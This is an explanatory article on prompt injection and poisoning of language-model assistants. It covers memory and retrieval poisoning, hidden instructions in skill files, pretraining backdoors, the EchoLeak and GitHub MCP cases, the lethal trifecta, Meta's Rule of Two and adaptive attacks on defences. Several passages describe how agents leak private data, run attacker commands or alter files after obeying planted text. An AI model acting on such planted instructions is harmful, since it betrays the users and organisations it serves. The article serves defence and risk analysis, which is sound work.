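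Das and colleagues tested a rule that prevents the assistant from saving anything in any session where it has read untrusted material. The rule cut the attack's success rate to 5 percent or less in every configuration, but at least one of the seven kinds of task stopped working entirely. The support assistant reads strangers' email in nearly every session, so the rule would let it save almost nothing.

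### Shared documents and settings files

The support assistant's help pages are stored data too. A false memory in a personal assistant affects one user, but an instruction planted in a help page can affect every customer whose question retrieves it. Deleting the page may not remove the instruction, because search systems often keep separate copies of a page's passages.

An outsider usually can't edit a company's help pages, but may not need to if the company also makes old support conversations searchable, because anyone who writes in can then add text to the store. One of the memory systems that Das and colleagues tested similarly cut past conversations into short passages and retrieved the eight closest to the user's latest message. The attack succeeded in 85 percent of runs with Gemini and 80 percent with GPT-5-mini.

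In *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)*, Atta, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) treat poisoned document stores and poisoned memory as one class of attack. They ran 1,700 tests on five models and report that up to 49 percent succeeded on the less protected models. The tests also included fake tools and other attacks, so that figure is not a success rate for poisoned documents alone.

Settings files are easier to overlook. Many agents load files of standing instructions, such as skills, which tell an agent how to do a certain kind of job. Chang and colleagues describe a case in which someone added an instruction in invisible characters to a legitimate skill for security advice. When a user invoked the installed skill, Claude also received the hidden text, which included a direction to run a command of the attacker's choice.

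A session with an empty memory is still not clean if it loads the altered file. The investigator has to compare the file with a known good copy, using software that reveals invisible characters. Every user who installed the file may have the same problem, so it can easily look like a fault in the model.

### Changing the weights through training data

The best-known experiment on data poisoning is reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training data.

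The aim was to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a run of random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish.

The researchers measured the attack's effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size, while 100 documents were not enough. The largest models had trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data,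 which would require far more material for a large model.

The result is easy to overstate. Anthropic describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviour they triggered as low-stakes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the experiment does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

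Two studies from 2026 help to fill these gaps. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, asked whether an outsider could get text into the training data by posting comments on websites. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found comments on 3.4 percent. They then replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages and ran standard cleaning software. The planted text survived extraction from the page 71.9 percent of the time, and 5.5 percent of what remained passed the filters. The chance for a page picked at random is therefore:

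0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 percent

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data. An attacker who skipped pages without comments would need to post only about 6,500 times if every site accepted the comment, and more if spam filters blocked some. The planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the poisoned documents in the earlier experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might not have the same effect.

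Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. When the planted text made up 0.1 percent of the training tokens, their largest model preferred the favoured company 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 52.5 percent for a clean model. After ordinary assistant training, the gap narrowed to 2.7 percentage points (54.0 against 51.3 percent).

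A more dangerous kind of backdoor lasted better. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur in a user's own request. The other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it.

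With 0.1 percent of the training text poisoned (about 500,000 documents), the largest agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of requests with the file path and 10.5 percent of requests with the rare string. The success rates for a single attempt were lower. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on only 1.4 percent of requests, even with 32 attempts.

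An attacker can make a raw model produce gibberish with 250 documents, but a working attack on an agent has so far taken many more. At the rate Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try commenting on about 380 million random pages to get 500,000 documents into the training data. Attackers have other routes, such as buying lapsed web addresses that a training dataset still lists.

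It is unclear whether larger models are more at risk. The backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted was stronger in larger models, while the bias towards a company faded more in larger models during later training. One possible reason is that ordinary training examples rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to remove the backdoor. Both experiments used models far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

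Backdoors also limit what the clean-session test can show. The poisoned agents produced the malicious command in 0.0 percent of samples when given ordinary requests for commands, and they did as well as clean models on standard tests. If the trigger is a rare string on a web page, removing the page stops the behaviour, just as it would with an injection, so the investigator has to examine the removed text. An injection contains an instruction that could explain the action, whereas a trigger may be meaningless. Running the same context on a model with different training data can also help, since the clean models in the experiment never produced the command, even when the trigger was present.

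### Conversations that later become training data

An attacker's message could affect a new model's weights if a developer trains that model on conversations with the old one. This usually happens during fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the training data, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

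Souly and colleagues, however, wrote both sides of the poisoned examples. An attacker chatting with a real product writes only the user's side, so he would have to get the model to produce the answer he wanted, then hope that the developer chose that conversation for training and left the answer unchanged. They suggest that an attacker might instead infiltrate the contractors who supply training examples, but note that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less closely.

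Later training may also deactivate a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2 percent of the 4,500 examples that taught a model to refuse made a backdoor work more than 90 percent of the time. Clean training on people's preferences between answers then deactivated a backdoor planted this way. The same kind of training barely affected the file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues had planted earlier in a model's development, whose success rate fell from 92.0 to 91.3 percent.

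### What each attack requires

To change the support assistant's output, an attacker only has to write something it will read, and he can keep trying. To change the weights, he has to get material into a training set without knowing which pages the developer will collect or how it will filter them. Then he has to wait for the new model, hope that later training has left the backdoor intact, and find a product that uses the model. The potential gain is larger, since one poisoned model could serve millions of people, but most criminals who want one customer's account have no reason to go to that trouble.

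When somebody says "the model was hacked", it is more likely that an attacker's text entered the context, either directly or from stored data, than that an attacker changed the model's weights. No attacker changed a model's weights in any of the nine cases compared earlier.

A claim that the weights changed needs more evidence than a bad output. It would be much stronger if the same behaviour appeared for customers who share no documents or settings, and if an earlier version of the model did not show it under the same conditions. Even then, the cause may be an ordinary update from the developer. To establish poisoning, someone would have to find the planted material in the training data or show that the behaviour depends on a specific trigger.

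## Tracing what a corrupted output can do

A language model only produces text, and that text causes harm only when a person believes it or software acts on it. Even after finding the source of a bad output, an investigator has to trace which people or software receive it next to judge how much damage it can do.

Sometimes a person receives the corrupted output. In an example from Chang and colleagues, a planted instruction makes an assistant report a $500 invoice total as $50. The loss depends on whether someone relies on the wrong figure before looking at the invoice. The support assistant's draft replies carry a similar risk. A planted help page could put a fraudster's phone number into a draft, but the number would do harm only if the staff member reviewing the draft missed it and the customer then rang it.

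The support assistant's reset tool sends the link to whatever address the model supplied, without checking it, and the attacker only has to open the link and choose a new password. The company could still stop him by requiring a code from the customer's phone on the reset page, so he would gain nothing even though the injection worked.

The program that displays the model's answer is easy to overlook. Chang and colleagues describe an attack on an assistant that runs in the Terminal application on a Mac. When the user asks about one customer in a spreadsheet, an instruction planted in a cell makes the model collect data from other rows and print it as a control sequence, a string that Terminal treats as a command. Terminal then looks up an internet address containing the data, which exposes the data to the attacker. The model called no tool, so a company that reviewed only the assistant's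 tools would have missed the danger.

### The confused deputy

The support assistant is a confused deputy because it uses the company's permissions for a stranger. Computer systems have always needed programs with more permissions than their users. On Unix, for example, the program that changes passwords can write to a file that ordinary users cannot change directly. It is safe because it checks who is asking and changes only that person's entry. A deputy becomes dangerous when it acts for someone without such a check.

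*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) compares a language model that reads outside email to one of these privileged Unix programs. The email is the unprivileged party that uses the model to reach protected data. The password program can identify the user who started it, but a tool call carries no record of whose text led to it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly argues that a valid credential may let an agent into a system but does not establish which actions somebody has authorised, so security teams must also verify whom the agent is acting for.

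Some deputies, like the support assistant, serve many people through one powerful account. Others work for one person with that person's own permissions. A company can often restrict what the powerful account can do, but restricting a person's own permissions is much harder because they need that access for their work.

### What data theft requires

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three capabilities that together expose an agent to data theft: access to private data, exposure to content an attacker can influence, and a way to send data out. Willison counts loading an image from the web as a way to send data out, because the image's address can contain stolen text. He also counts showing the user a link to click.

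Willison adds that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent that has all three capabilities, but success rates vary a great deal between models. Checking for the three capabilities is more reliable for ruling out theft than for predicting it, because an agent that lacks any one of them cannot deliver private data to an attacker in this way.

The support assistant has access to private data and reads email from strangers. It saves its replies as drafts, so another customer's record would reach the attacker only if a staff member sent the draft. The reset tool is the weak point because it sends a message to any address the model supplies. The message contains no customer record, but anyone who has the link in it can get into the account.

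In one of Willison's examples, an attacker emails somebody's AI assistant and asks it to forward the owner's password-reset emails to him, then delete them. Restricting the support company's tool to addresses on file wouldn't prevent this attack. The reset link would go to the right customer, but if she has an agent that reads and forwards her mail, the attacker could request a reset in her name and try to get the link from her agent, which the company doesn't control.

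Willison's condition covers only theft. An attacker who got the support assistant to send 10,000 reset links to their rightful owners would steal nothing but could overwhelm the company with worried customers.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's condition and extends it to harmful actions. It considers three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
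- B: the agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking.

Until research provides a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in one session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does.

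The support assistant has all three. It needs A because anyone may write to it, not only senders the company already trusts, and it needs B to look up customers who are locked out, so the company has to restrict C. In Meta's example, an email agent keeps A and B by sending messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. For the support assistant, that means limiting the reset tool to the address on file and keeping the staff review that its drafts already get.

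An agent can also change configuration during a session. For instance, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens any internal system.

The rule has a gap, as Willison pointed out in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Meta's diagram marks the combination of A and C as safe, but an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without any private data. For example, if an agent updates a company's public help pages from customers' suggestions, a fraudster could get it to publish his own phone number. Meta could answer that the help pages are a sensitive system, which would bring in B, but then the rule would depend on the developer identifying every sensitive system. Meta also warns that the rule does not cover false information in an agent's answers, and that a design that follows it can still fail if users confirm warnings blindly.

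### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. In January 2025 Ravia's team at the security start-up Aim Security found that an outsider could steal information from it by sending one email. They called the attack EchoLeak, and its number in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe an attacker who cannot log in to Copilot and has no inside access. For the attack to succeed, all of the following had to hold:

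1. The email reached an employee's mailbox. It was plain text, with no attachment for a malware scanner to find.
2. Microsoft's detector for injections let it through. The researchers had worded the instructions as if for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI.
3. The employee asked Copilot a question, and Copilot's search retrieved the email. To improve the odds, the researchers divided a long email into sections on common office topics.
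4. The context contained something worth stealing, such as an internal file or an earlier part of the conversation.
5. The model followed the instruction and wrote the most sensitive item into the web address of an image.
6. Copilot's filter for outside links missed the address, because it did not recognise a less common way of writing one.
7. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically.
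8. The page's security policy, which limits the sites that images may come from, allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. That service contacted the attacker's server and so delivered the data.

The researchers called this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything, though she still had to ask Copilot a question.

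The attack was less fragile than its eight conditions make it look, because the gaps in the detector, the link filter and the image policy were in Microsoft's product and not specific to any one customer. For an attacker who had found them, the main uncertainty would have been whether Copilot would retrieve his email and follow its instructions. Finding the gaps did take skill. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the team spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned.

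Microsoft tried to fix the flaw in April, found more problems in May and finished the repair on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. Its co-founder Adir Gruss told Goldman that five months was a very long time for this kind of repair.

Nobody has reported a victim. Microsoft said it had dealt with the flaw before it affected any customers, and a 14 June 2025 assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, included in the GCVE (2025) vulnerability record, lists exploitation as "none". This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Reddy and Gujral note, the leak would have looked like a broken link or image, so a victim would have had little to report. Microsoft was best placed to look for misuse because it ran the service that forwarded the data, but its statement to Goldman did not explain how it had checked.

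The record also contains two severity scores out of ten, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Much of the difference arises because Microsoft counted the harm as spreading beyond the vulnerable component. Both are base scores, which measure how easily someone could exploit the flaw and how bad the result would be, but not how likely anyone was to try.

It is unclear whether a cautious customer could have prevented the attack. Aim Security states on its *EchoLeak* page that organisations can configure Copilot to ignore outside email, while Ravia writes that, to the team's knowledge, no administrator setting would have helped. Reddy and Gujral mention that Microsoft's patches reportedly added such options, which may explain the disagreement.

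### The GitHub case

The GitHub attack did not need a gap in any filter. GitHub stores code in public or private repositories. A developer can connect an agent to his account through GitHub's MCP server, a program that lets the agent use GitHub's functions as tools. MCP (Model Context Protocol) is a common standard for such connections.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration on an account with one public repository and several private ones. The researchers posted on the public repository a problem report containing an instruction, then asked Claude 4 Opus to look through the open reports. Claude read the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public one. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the owner's salary and his plan to move to South America.

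| What had to hold | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|
| Strangers could post reports on the public repository | Accepting reports only from known contributors |
| The agent's access also covered the private repositories | An access token limited to the public repository |
| The owner asked the agent to go through the reports | Reading the reports himself |
| The model followed the planted instruction | A model that ignored it |
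| The agent could read private repositories and write to the public one in the same session | A rule that allows one repository per session |
| The owner let tool calls run automatically, or approved them without noticing the problem | Careful reading of each request |

Claude Desktop, the application in the demonstration, asks its user to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs points out that many users choose "Always Allow" instead. A test that Willison reported on in August 2026 suggests that confirmation may offer little protection even when users leave it on. During a programming session, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one request that the organisers had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent refused it. Anthropic published the figure to support its own automatic checker, so it had an interest in the result.

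Microsoft could fix Copilot for all customers at once because it ran every part of the system. Invariant Labs argues that GitHub could not do the same by patching its server, because the server's code had no flaw. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also attributes the leak to the agent's access to the user's account rather than to a bug. The fix is therefore up to whoever combines the tools, who can use a narrower token or limit each session to one repository. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, but a developer can limit a token without it.

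Invariant Labs reported no attack on a real user. The AI Incident Database lists the case as *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), but that entry reproduces the researchers' own post, so it records a demonstration.

### The argument that the model is incidental

Some security engineers think the danger of prompt injection is overrated because most of the serious cases look to them like ordinary failures of access control, the rules for who may do what in a computer system. They argue that if a model's text led to a loss, some other software carried out a request it should have refused, so the repair should be made in that software.

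Suppose the Chevrolet dealer's chatbot had controlled a sales tool that took a car's number and a price, and the one-dollar sale had gone through. The sceptics would blame the sales system for accepting a price from outside when it could have looked up the correct one. Anyone able to call that system directly could have bought the car for a dollar without the chatbot.

The sceptics apply the same reasoning to an assistant that reveals one customer's data to another. They think it should run with the permissions of the customer it is serving. If it still leaks data, there is a hole that the customer could have used without the assistant. They do blame the model when it writes something embarrassing, but they consider this minor, since anyone can fake a screenshot of a chatbot by editing the page in a browser.

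They make exceptions for applications in which an AI has wide powers and works out of its user's sight. One example is a programming assistant that can reach private repositories while it reads a stranger's code, but only if the user has switched off approvals or approves everything without looking. The other is a web browser operated by an AI, which may handle bank details.

The argument fits the support assistant well, since its reset tool should never have accepted an arbitrary address. But the model still played a part, because the attacker could not have called the tool himself. The model exposed the flaw to anyone with an email address, when otherwise the risk would have come mainly from dishonest staff or someone who had broken in.

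The sceptics can also explain much of the GitHub case. In the Hacker News discussion *GitHub MCP exploited*, the commenter losvedir pointed out that GitHub offers tokens limited to a single repository. Such a token would have been enough if the owner only wanted help with public problem reports, and it would have kept the agent from reading anything private. But if he wanted the agent to fix the public game with code from a private project, it needed access to both.

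### When the permissions are correct

EchoLeak is harder for the sceptics to explain. Copilot could read only what the employee was entitled to read, which is the arrangement the sceptics recommend. Access control let Copilot open the files because the employee's account had permission, without checking whether the employee or a stranger's email had caused Copilot to use them.

A sceptic could answer that the data escaped through conventional flaws in the link filter and the image policy. Ravia agrees that the attack combined traditional weaknesses with new ones. Willison lists 14 earlier demonstrations of data theft from AI products, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023, and writes that vendors promptly fixed almost all such flaws, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave.

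Blocking outgoing communication works less well when the agent's job includes sending messages. An agent that manages a mailbox may have to read mail from strangers, search older messages and send replies. Its owner is entitled to do all of that, so a list of permissions cannot distinguish a reply she wanted from one that a stranger requested. An article in SC Media calls this dangerous combination "the architectural cost of usefulness" and notes that confining an agent to a restricted environment does not stop it from misusing the access it needs.

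Some attacks do not need a way to send data out. In July 2026 Willison described an attack that Håkon Måløy demonstrated against Copilot for Word. Hidden instructions in a source document changed the document that the user was drafting and copied themselves into it, so they could spread when someone used the new document as a source. Copilot edited only the document the user had asked it to edit. Microsoft had 144 days to work on the problem before publication, but Willison reported that no mitigation yet covered the whole class of attack.

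The table applies the sceptics' argument to each case by showing what an injection could still do if the agent had only the access its job required.

| Case | Did the system allow more than the job required? | What an injection could still do after a repair |
|---|---|---|
| Car sold for a dollar | Yes, the sales tool accepted the model's price | Make the chatbot quote a false price |
| Support assistant | Yes, the reset tool accepted any address | Send unwanted links to their rightful owners |
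| GitHub, public reports only | Yes, the token covered private repositories | Make unwanted changes to the public repository |
| GitHub, work on both repositories | No | Publish private material |
| EchoLeak | Not in what Copilot could read, but the browser could contact the attacker's server through Teams | Give the employee a false answer |
| Mailbox agent that forwards reset links | No | Hand over the link |
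| Copilot for Word | No | Alter documents and spread |

Part of the disagreement is over what "access control" means. Reddy and Gujral classify Copilot's retrieval of the outside email as, among other things, broken access control, while the official vulnerability record classifies EchoLeak as an injection flaw. If access control includes rules about whose text may influence an action, the sceptics are right about EchoLeak and the mailbox agent too. But to enforce such a rule, the software would have to track where each piece of text came from and restrict what the agent does after reading it. Tightening a file permission or limiting an access token would not do this, and designs that attempt it make the agent somewhat less useful.

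## Reading success rates from laboratory tests

In almost every attack described so far, the model follows a planted instruction at some point. Researchers measure how often this happens by running a model many times in a simulated application, and report the result as an attack success rate. Published rates range from zero to 100 percent, sometimes for the same defence. Much of the variation comes from how the testers counted, how many tries they allowed and what the attacker knew.

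### Attempts and scenarios

A scenario is a fixed situation with one goal for the attacker, such as a support assistant with a full inbox and a stranger who wants another customer's reset link. An attempt is one run of the model in that scenario with one version of the planted text. The attempt-level rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, and the scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

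Suppose testers make 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, all of them against the support assistant. The attempt-level rate is 2 percent and the scenario-level rate is 10 percent, but 20 percent of the attempts against the support assistant succeed.

A simple formula connects the two rates when attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

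P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Conversely, if attackers with 100 attempts each get through in 1 percent of scenarios, the chance of success per attempt is 1 − 0.99^(1/100), or about 0.01 percent. Two reports can therefore both give a success rate of 1 percent even though a single attempt is about 100 times more likely to succeed in one than in the other.

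In Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, one of its older models, an automated attacker had 100 attempts in each simulated environment. With improved safeguards, 1.4 percent of the attacks the model encountered succeeded. This figure is easy to misread as the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 100 attempts. If the attempts were independent, that chance would be 76 percent.

### Why attempts are rarely independent

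The true chance was probably lower than 76 percent, because successes tend to cluster in a few weak scenarios. The clearest example is in the system card, or pre-release test report, that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. In one test, the model operated a computer through its graphical interface while an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Without added safeguards, 0.54 percent of attempts succeeded. At that rate, the formula predicts at least one success in about nine scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only one. All of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came in that scenario, where the attacker succeeded about 7.5 percent of the time.

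A company that applies the 0.54 percent figure to its own assistant would probably overestimate or underestimate the risk, because its assistant might resemble the 13 scenarios that resisted attack or the one that didn't.

When the chance of success differs between scenarios, putting the average into the formula always overestimates how many scenarios the attacker will break. Further successes in a scenario he has already broken raise the attempt-level rate without adding to the number of broken scenarios. The same effect appears as the number of attempts grows. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. Starting from 4.7 percent, the formula gives 38 percent for ten attempts,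 which is fairly close, and 99 percent for 100, which is far too high.

Learning has the opposite effect, since an attacker who studies his failures can make later attempts more likely to succeed. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) followed this process over long campaigns in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets, including an authentication token, into the system prompt of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off. A second copy of the model tried to extract the secrets through the chat, which makes this a test of direct injection. Each round, the attacking copy sent ten messages, kept the best five and rewrote them for the next.

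After 25 rounds, or 250 messages, most of the defences had begun to leak, but none had broken completely. The researchers then continued each campaign until a reply scored at least 0.9 out of 1, the value of all three secrets together. A filter on incoming messages lasted 39 rounds, and security rules in the system prompt lasted 49. Placing those rules at both the start and the end of the prompt lasted 277 rounds, the longest of any single defence that failed. Scores stayed near zero for most of each campaign, then jumped in a single round. Anyone who stopped at 250 messages and put the observed rate into the formula would have missed the jump.

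An attacker can also send one text to many targets. The expected number of successes is then the number of targets multiplied by p, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If 10,000 agents read a web page and each has a 0.2 percent chance of following the instructions planted there, the attack will succeed 20 times on average. The actual number could be much higher or lower, because agents that run on the same model tend to share weaknesses.

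### What the testers counted as a success

The study by Cui and colleagues, which found that planted tasks succeeded more often when a model's usage policy allowed them, also shows how strongly the test design affects the success rate. The researchers tested every combination of 37 applications, 185 planted tasks and 21 ways of introducing a task, 143,745 queries in all. They divided each of these three into two kinds, giving eight settings. The table shows the average success rate in each setting for three models, Llama3-8B, Mixtral-8x22B and GPT-4o-mini.

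| Application and planted task | Plain wording | Elaborate wording |
|---|---|---|
| Published system prompt, allowed task | 62.3% | 42.7% |
| Published system prompt, prohibited task | 17.4% | 11.2% |
| Laboratory task, allowed task | 36.8% | 18.0% |
| Laboratory task, prohibited task | 9.6% | 4.7% |

The highest rate is 13 times the lowest, even though the models are the same. A vendor could quote 62 percent to alarm customers or 5 percent to reassure them.

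Cui and colleagues describe the 37 applications as real-world, but seven are standard laboratory exercises such as spam detection. The other thirty are system prompts from GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that people publish for others to use. The researchers ran all of them on their own set-up and attacked no live product. They left out tools to isolate whether the model takes up the planted task, so a success means that the model answered that task, and no data or money could move as a result.

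Another model judged the answers, counting an attack as successful if the response was relevant to the planted task and was not a refusal. Its judgments matched the researchers' own labels 92 percent of the time. That 8 percent error rate matters little for a result of 62 percent, but it is larger than the lowest figure in the table.

The published system prompts did worse than the laboratory exercises, and Cui and colleagues conclude that laboratory tests underestimate the danger to real applications, but their examples support a narrower conclusion. The most vulnerable application, a virtual girlfriend, took up planted tasks 63 percent of the time, while a spam detector did so 6 percent of the time. One planted task asked for an analysis of electric car sales. A companion chatbot that answers such a question has gone off topic, but its job is very open-ended and its user has lost almost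 nothing. The study is good evidence that a vague system prompt makes a model easier to divert, but weaker evidence about theft, which would require tools and a harmful goal.

A newer model did not necessarily do better. GPT-5-mini followed 24.2 percent of the planted tasks overall, compared with 16.6 percent for the older GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5-mini followed 43 percent of the allowed tasks and 10 percent of the prohibited ones, so it was still vulnerable to attackers who ask for something ordinary, as they would with a support assistant.

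### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Many tests of defences reuse a fixed list of planted texts that worked on an earlier model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to the particular defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports adaptive attacks on 12 defences, two of which were aimed mainly at jailbreaks. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

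The automated attacks worked in a loop. A program proposed planted texts, ran them against the defended model, scored the results and used the best-scoring texts to propose the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrote the most promising texts. In another, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the attacking model to write better attacks. They also held an online competition with more than 500 human participants.

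Spotlighting, which marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted passages, let through as few as 1 percent of the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo tests, but the adaptive attack succeeded against it more than 95 percent of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injections, the success rate rose from 2 percent with fixed attacks to 96 percent with the adaptive attack. Three of four separate detectors let through more than 90 percent of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71 percent. Many of the successful texts presented the attacker's goal as an office procedure required before the user's task. A detector would struggle to block such texts without also blocking ordinary office mail.

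The two methods gave very different results for StruQ, a defence that trains a model to separate instructions from data. When Cui and colleagues applied it to Llama3-8B, their fixed list of attacks succeeded 0.47 percent of the time, down from about 30 percent without a defence. When Nasr and colleagues let an attacker adapt its attacks to StruQ, it succeeded in every case they tested. The adaptive attacker only had to make the model print a certain word, but that difference in goals can hardly explain the whole gap. The fixed-list test mainly showed that StruQ stops the attacks on that list.

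Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power, who in some tests could see the detector's confidence score or knew exactly how the defence worked. They defend this as normal practice in security research, where a defence should hold even if the attacker understands it. That is the right standard for testing a developer's claim to have solved the problem. But the study did not set out to measure how difficult the attacks were. Someone judging whether a petty fraudster could defeat a support assistant also needs to know how much effort and computing power an attack takes, and a success rate of 95 percent with unlimited effort does not show this.

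Two of their results suggest that limited knowledge would not stop a capable attacker. A defence called MELON runs the model a second time without the user's real request and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. The automated attack succeeded 76 percent of the time without information about MELON and 95 percent of the time with that information. In the competition, people broke every scenario despite having limited information and feedback. On a subset that allowed comparison, the automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time and the humans 100 percent. The human figure means only that at least one participant succeeded each time.

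### Developers' figures for current models

Some developers now publish the results of prompt injection tests with their models. The most detailed recent results are in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5. The table gives the results with extended thinking, a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts.

| Setting | Attacker and attempts per scenario | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
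|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Automated, 200 | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use | Automated, 200 | 0.54% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Web browser | Professional testers, 10 | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 scenarios | No successes in 129 scenarios |

The safeguards in the coding and computer tests were probes, which inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. The browser test used a stronger safeguard called auto mode, which combines probes with a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls.

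The gap between two models also depends on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. In the browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 3.70 percent of attempts on Opus 5 and 0.93 percent on the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5, a fourfold difference, but the number of broken scenarios was similar, at 11 and nine. Small differences in these counts can also be due to chance. When Anthropic added probes to Claude Mythos 5 in the coding test, the share of successful attempts fell slightly, from 0.45 to 0.41 percent, but the number of broken scenarios rose from eight to 11. The probes are very unlikely to have made the model easier to attack, so a difference of three scenarios in 40 is weak evidence of a real difference in security.

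Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model states that it performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test reported, and the company's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) calls it more resistant. The Opus 5 figures are thus a reasonable and perhaps slightly pessimistic guide to the newer model, as far as a developer's tests of its own product can be trusted.

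The Opus 5 card also compares models from different companies, using a set of attacks that Gray Swan built with the UK's AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and several developers. Contestants wrote the attacks in a competition, and the organisers kept 1,130 that worked on many different models. The attackers' goals included stealing private data, destroying files and moving money. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.2 percent of cases with one attempt and 2.0 percent with 15. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, were 3.1 and 20.0 percent. With 15 attempts, the rate was 43.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, the low-cost version, and 16.5 percent for Meta's Muse Spark, the lowest outside Anthropic.

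Anthropic ran the comparison and its own models did best, so the results call for some caution. The conditions did not obviously favour Anthropic, since it tested its own models without added safeguards and its rivals' models through public services that may have had them. But the attacks were fixed in advance. An attacker who could revise each attempt would probably succeed more often against all of these models, and the ranking might change.

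OpenAI has published its own figures for GPT-5.6. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports a low failure rate for attacks typed directly into the chat and higher rates for attacks that arrive through tools and outside content. Anyone choosing a model for an assistant that reads strangers' email needs the rates for attacks that arrive through outside content.

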